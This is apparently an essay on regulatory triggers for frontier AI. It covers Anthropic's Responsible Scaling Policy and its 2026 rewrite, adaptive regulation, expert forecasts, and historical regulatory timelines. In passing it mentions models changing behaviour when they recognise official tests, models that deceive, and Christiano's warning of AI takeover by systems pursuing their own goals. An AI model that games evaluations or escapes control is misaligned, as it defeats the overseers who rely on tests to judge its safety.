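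A validated test is easier to defend in court than an incident as grounds for regulation, but companies that dislike the rule can always ask for another validation study. Nobody knows when alignment will have a test as widely accepted as the randomised drug trial, so a government that waited for one before passing any rules might never pass them.

A law can set a date for regulation to begin, whatever the evidence shows by then. The AI Act gave the European Commission power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, and officials did not first have to prove that any model was dangerous. A legislature could similarly require developers to submit safety cases from 2029 unless it votes otherwise. Companies that wanted a delay would then have to win a vote rather than block one. The date may still be far too early or too late.

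The United States banned CFC spray cans after a White House task force had made its call for regulation depend on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. AISI's directors gave the British prime minister a graver warning in November 2026, but no law sets out what should follow from it. A named body must be independent of the ministers who receive its findings, and those findings must have a legal consequence.

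Governments can combine triggers. Suppose two triggers each fire for 60 per cent of real dangers and 10 per cent of imaginary ones, independently of each other. A rule that takes effect when either fires will apply to 84 per cent of the real dangers and 19 per cent of the imaginary ones. If both must fire, the figures fall to 36 per cent and 1 per cent. Requiring only one trigger suits a light duty, such as extra reporting, while requiring both suits a burdensome duty that officials could not easily reverse. Combining triggers helps less if both rely on the same developer's tests, because one mistake can then stop both from firing.

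A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. If a trigger only starts the work of drafting a law, it has to fire years before the danger arrives. A legislature can save most of that time by passing the law in advance and having it take effect when the trigger fires.

### What became of developers' own triggers

AI developers have already tried setting triggers for themselves. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if its models reach a certain capability. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, much as NIH had grouped laboratory precautions into levels P1 to P4. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

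Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such capable models would need. It hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too.

Some of this worked. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, says the commitment pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the third level in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. The frameworks also informed the laws in California, New York and the EU.

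The thresholds worked less well as triggers. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same. Governments had never promised to act on its thresholds, and they mostly did not.

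On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also argued that no developer could meet the highest levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was not currently possible.

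The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four further revisions.

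The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider this a broken promise, and some now think developers' safety commitments are worthless. The old policy did produce real safeguards, so calling such commitments worthless goes too far. But Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very hard. A company can rewrite its own trigger when obeying it would be most expensive. A law would also bind the company's competitors, which would remove its best excuse for not pausing. California's statute only partly solves this problem, because the safety plans it requires developers to follow are ones they write themselves.

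The same thresholds would have been just as vague in law. Officials would have faced the same inconclusive biology tests, with less access to the models. But a statute could specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, it could require the stricter safeguards unless the developer can show that the risk is low, which is roughly the rule Anthropic followed voluntarily.

### Adaptive regulation

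If a trigger may wrongly bring a rule into force, the rule should be easy to revise. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* identifies four relevant features of new technologies: regulators start with little information, the technology keeps changing, the best and worst outcomes may be extreme, and people may react to the rule itself.

Regular reviews, in which officials adjust a rule as evidence comes in, deal with the first two, as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels did for ozone. Reviews are much less useful for extreme outcomes, because they depend on experience, and a catastrophe would do too much harm before officials could learn from it. The paper instead recommends specifying the extreme outcome and working through scenarios before there is any sign of it.

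The fourth feature creates what the paper calls "reactive" risks. A company may get around a rule, as AI developers can with computing-power thresholds, or its users may turn against the rule. A model can also change its behaviour when it recognises an official test. At each review, regulators could compare the measure they regulate with one that companies have little reason to manipulate, such as the number of break-ins reported by victims. If test scores improve but break-ins continue, companies or their models have probably adapted to the test.

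No rule will anticipate every reaction, so the paper advises governments to prepare for harm as well as try to prevent it. For AI agents that attack computer systems, this might mean backup systems for hospitals and a quick way to disconnect infected machines. These preparations help even if regulation starts late.

How often to review the rules is a harder question for AI than it was for ozone. The Montreal Protocol allows up to four years between reviews, during which AI developers may release several generations of models. But a company cannot plan a large data centre if its legal duties change every few months. A regulator could update its tests and thresholds often, but change the underlying duties rarely and with advance notice.

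### How much time research has

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about when to act, because they differ on how soon AI could become uncontrollable. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, thinks there is very little time. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. He told the audience that the odds are "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as they can (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

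A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk over the next year at nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He was alarmed partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His percentages are personal judgements, but if they are even roughly right, a ten-year research programme like the one on acid rain would finish far too late to help.

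Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models now, though he admits that few people agree. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his fear that "our brakes are not good enough". If a model proved dangerous and its developer stopped work, a rival state might already have stolen it and carried on. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano thinks fixing this would take at least months and possibly a year.

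Better security would therefore answer his argument for an immediate stop. It would not remove his wider fear, because he thinks no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence, though strong evidence for one approach might change his mind. His argument also shows that a trigger is useless if nobody can carry out the response, which is a reason to require stronger security before agreeing on any threshold for a pause.

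Amodei would slow development without halting it. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study real examples. In terms of the solvent calculation, both the value of information and the cost of waiting for it have risen.

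Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with the same kind of access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would check the training process as well as the finished model and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies. Further development would depend on the evaluators confirming that a model was adequately safe. Amodei has a commercial interest in such a requirement, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. This does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for the state, rather than the developer, to choose the evaluators.

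Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. Europe's law on genetically modified organisms is some evidence against her second point, since 38 years will pass between its adoption and the first broad exemption for edited plants. Her first point may still hold, but whether a 38-year delay is the smaller loss depends on how likely one thinks human extinction is.

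Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will change much more slowly. For example, AI might help discover a drug in days, but clinical trials would still take years. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on aligning the models or restricting access to them. This view favours public spending on defences and measurement, along with reform of existing institutions.

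Organisations change slowly, which is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden economic upheaval. Their slowness is less reassuring about the attack on Hugging Face, which did not depend on any customer adopting the model. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that agents still have to get past real defences, and that stronger defences would help regardless of the attacker's goal.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could shorten everyone's timetable. They plan to give agents long, open-ended research tasks regularly for early warning of this. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers started to accept such papers, the case for expecting slow change would be weaker, though Kapoor and colleagues have not said what rule they would then support.

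In March 2025, three researchers at the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, wrote that there was very little evidence about what to regulate in AI, or even whether to regulate it (Wallsten, Lam and Lovin, *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*). They recommended public funding for research, better measurement standards and systematic records of AI's benefits and harms. They described AI systems that escape human control as a potentially very harmful but very improbable danger. They also wrote that nobody has reliable estimates of either the harm or the probability, which undermines their description of the danger as very improbable.

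Wallsten and colleagues would have policymakers consider intervening on biased AI systems if measurements showed that the problem persisted and companies failed to correct it. By the same reasoning, more break-ins after developers had promised to prevent them should count in favour of regulation. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standard, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, which could supply this evidence. The system would be less useful for settling the argument with Christiano, who fears a harm that might not appear in the records until it was too late to respond.

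### How long earlier governments took

The table shows how many years passed between the first warning and each step, and what happened just before it. The public study column includes official inquiries as well as funded research.

| Case | First warning | Public study | Safety terms on research money | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1824, the *Aetna* explosion | 1830 (6 years), the *Helen McGregor* explosion | None | 1838 (14 years), the *Moselle* explosion; a stronger act in 1852 (28 years) |
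| Drug safety, US | 1961, birth defects linked to thalidomide | None before the law | None | 1962 (1 year), the same birth defects |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1971, a plan to put tumour-virus genes into bacteria | By 1977 (6 years), fears about modified bacteria | 1976 (5 years), the Asilomar conference | No federal law; a Cambridge ordinance in 1977 (6 years), plans for a laboratory |
| Ozone, US | 1974, a chemical hypothesis | By 1975 (1 year), congressional hearings | None | 1978 (4 years), the Academy's report; the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987 (13 years) |
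| Acid rain, US | 1970s, scientists' suspicions | 1980 (up to 10 years), President Carter's proposal | None | 1990 (10 to 20 years), President Bush's proposal |
| Modified organisms, Europe | 1974, the scientists' letter on recombinant DNA | By 2010, after the law | None | 1990 (16 years), before farmers grew modified crops commercially |
| Embryo research, Britain | 1978, the first IVF baby | By 1984 (6 years), the Warnock committee | None; voluntary licences from 1985 | 1990 (12 years), the committee's advice and a bill that nearly banned the research |
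| Nanomaterials, US | By 2003 | 2003, an act of Congress | None; voluntary reporting from 2008 | 2017 (about 14 years), a poor response to voluntary reporting |
| Gain-of-function research, US | By 2014 | Not a separate step | 2014, a pause in new funding | No federal law by late 2026 |

These intervals depend on which warning is counted as the first. Counting from the Philadelphia panel of 1817 would add seven years to every figure in the first row. Industrial chemicals are missing because no single warning covers tens of thousands of substances.

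Legislators or regulators imposed binding rules within five years in only two cases, drugs and CFC spray cans. In both, a workable remedy already existed. Drugs could be tested in randomised trials, and spray cans could use other propellants. Governments took much longer where they had no cheap remedy or could not agree on one. The strength of the warning does not explain these quick responses, since birth defects were a visible disaster but nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

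Governments attached conditions to research funding only in the two cases where the research itself was the danger, so most had no step between paying for a study and passing a law.

### How far the cases transfer to AI

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none is a perfect match. It argues that the right governance model depends on factors such as how much money a developer needs, how serious the risks are, whether experts agree about them, and whether the technology depends on physical things that inspectors can control.

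By these criteria, a system that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on special equipment might suit international controls like those on nuclear technology. A dangerous system that many people could build is closer to genetic engineering, and one that poses little risk could be governed more loosely, like the internet. Frontier AI fits more than one of these categories. Training the best models takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can copy them like any other file.

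Encryption shows what can happen when a state tries to control a file or an idea. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Vermeer finds that the policy probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The restrictions also led engineers to build deliberately weak options into some standards, and security flaws caused by those options were still being found in 2023. The government removed most of the controls within a few years of a 1996 National Academies report that criticized them.

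Boilers and CFCs were much easier to regulate in this respect, because an inspector could visit a boat and only a few companies made most of the CFCs. These cases are therefore a better guide to rules on data centres and laboratories than to rules on models whose weights have already spread.

Voluntary restraint that worked in one field may not work in another. Researchers everywhere observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA. In 2015 many scientists called for a moratorium on editing human embryos in ways that children would inherit, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first edited babies. Other researchers had known of the work and had not stopped it. The scientist had broken Chinese rules and went to prison for three years, but only after the babies were born. AI developers compete for far more money than biologists did in 1974, so a voluntary pause would be harder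 to sustain.

The way these cases were chosen also means they cannot show how often an approach succeeds. Vermeer chose his four technologies partly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, and partly because they differ from one another, which is a sensible way to find varied lessons. Historians wrote about the boilers, ozone and other cases in the table because those cases involved famous disasters, bitter disputes or celebrated treaties. A suspected danger that a small study ruled out leaves little to write about, so the sample probably understates how often waiting for research was right.

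Vermeer defines failure narrowly, as a breach of existing controls whose result is widely considered bad. This would exclude harms that no rule covered and rules that stopped useful work while everyone obeyed them. The record of past technologies also cannot include a catastrophe that left nobody to record it, so a government can learn almost nothing from that record about how likely such a catastrophe is.
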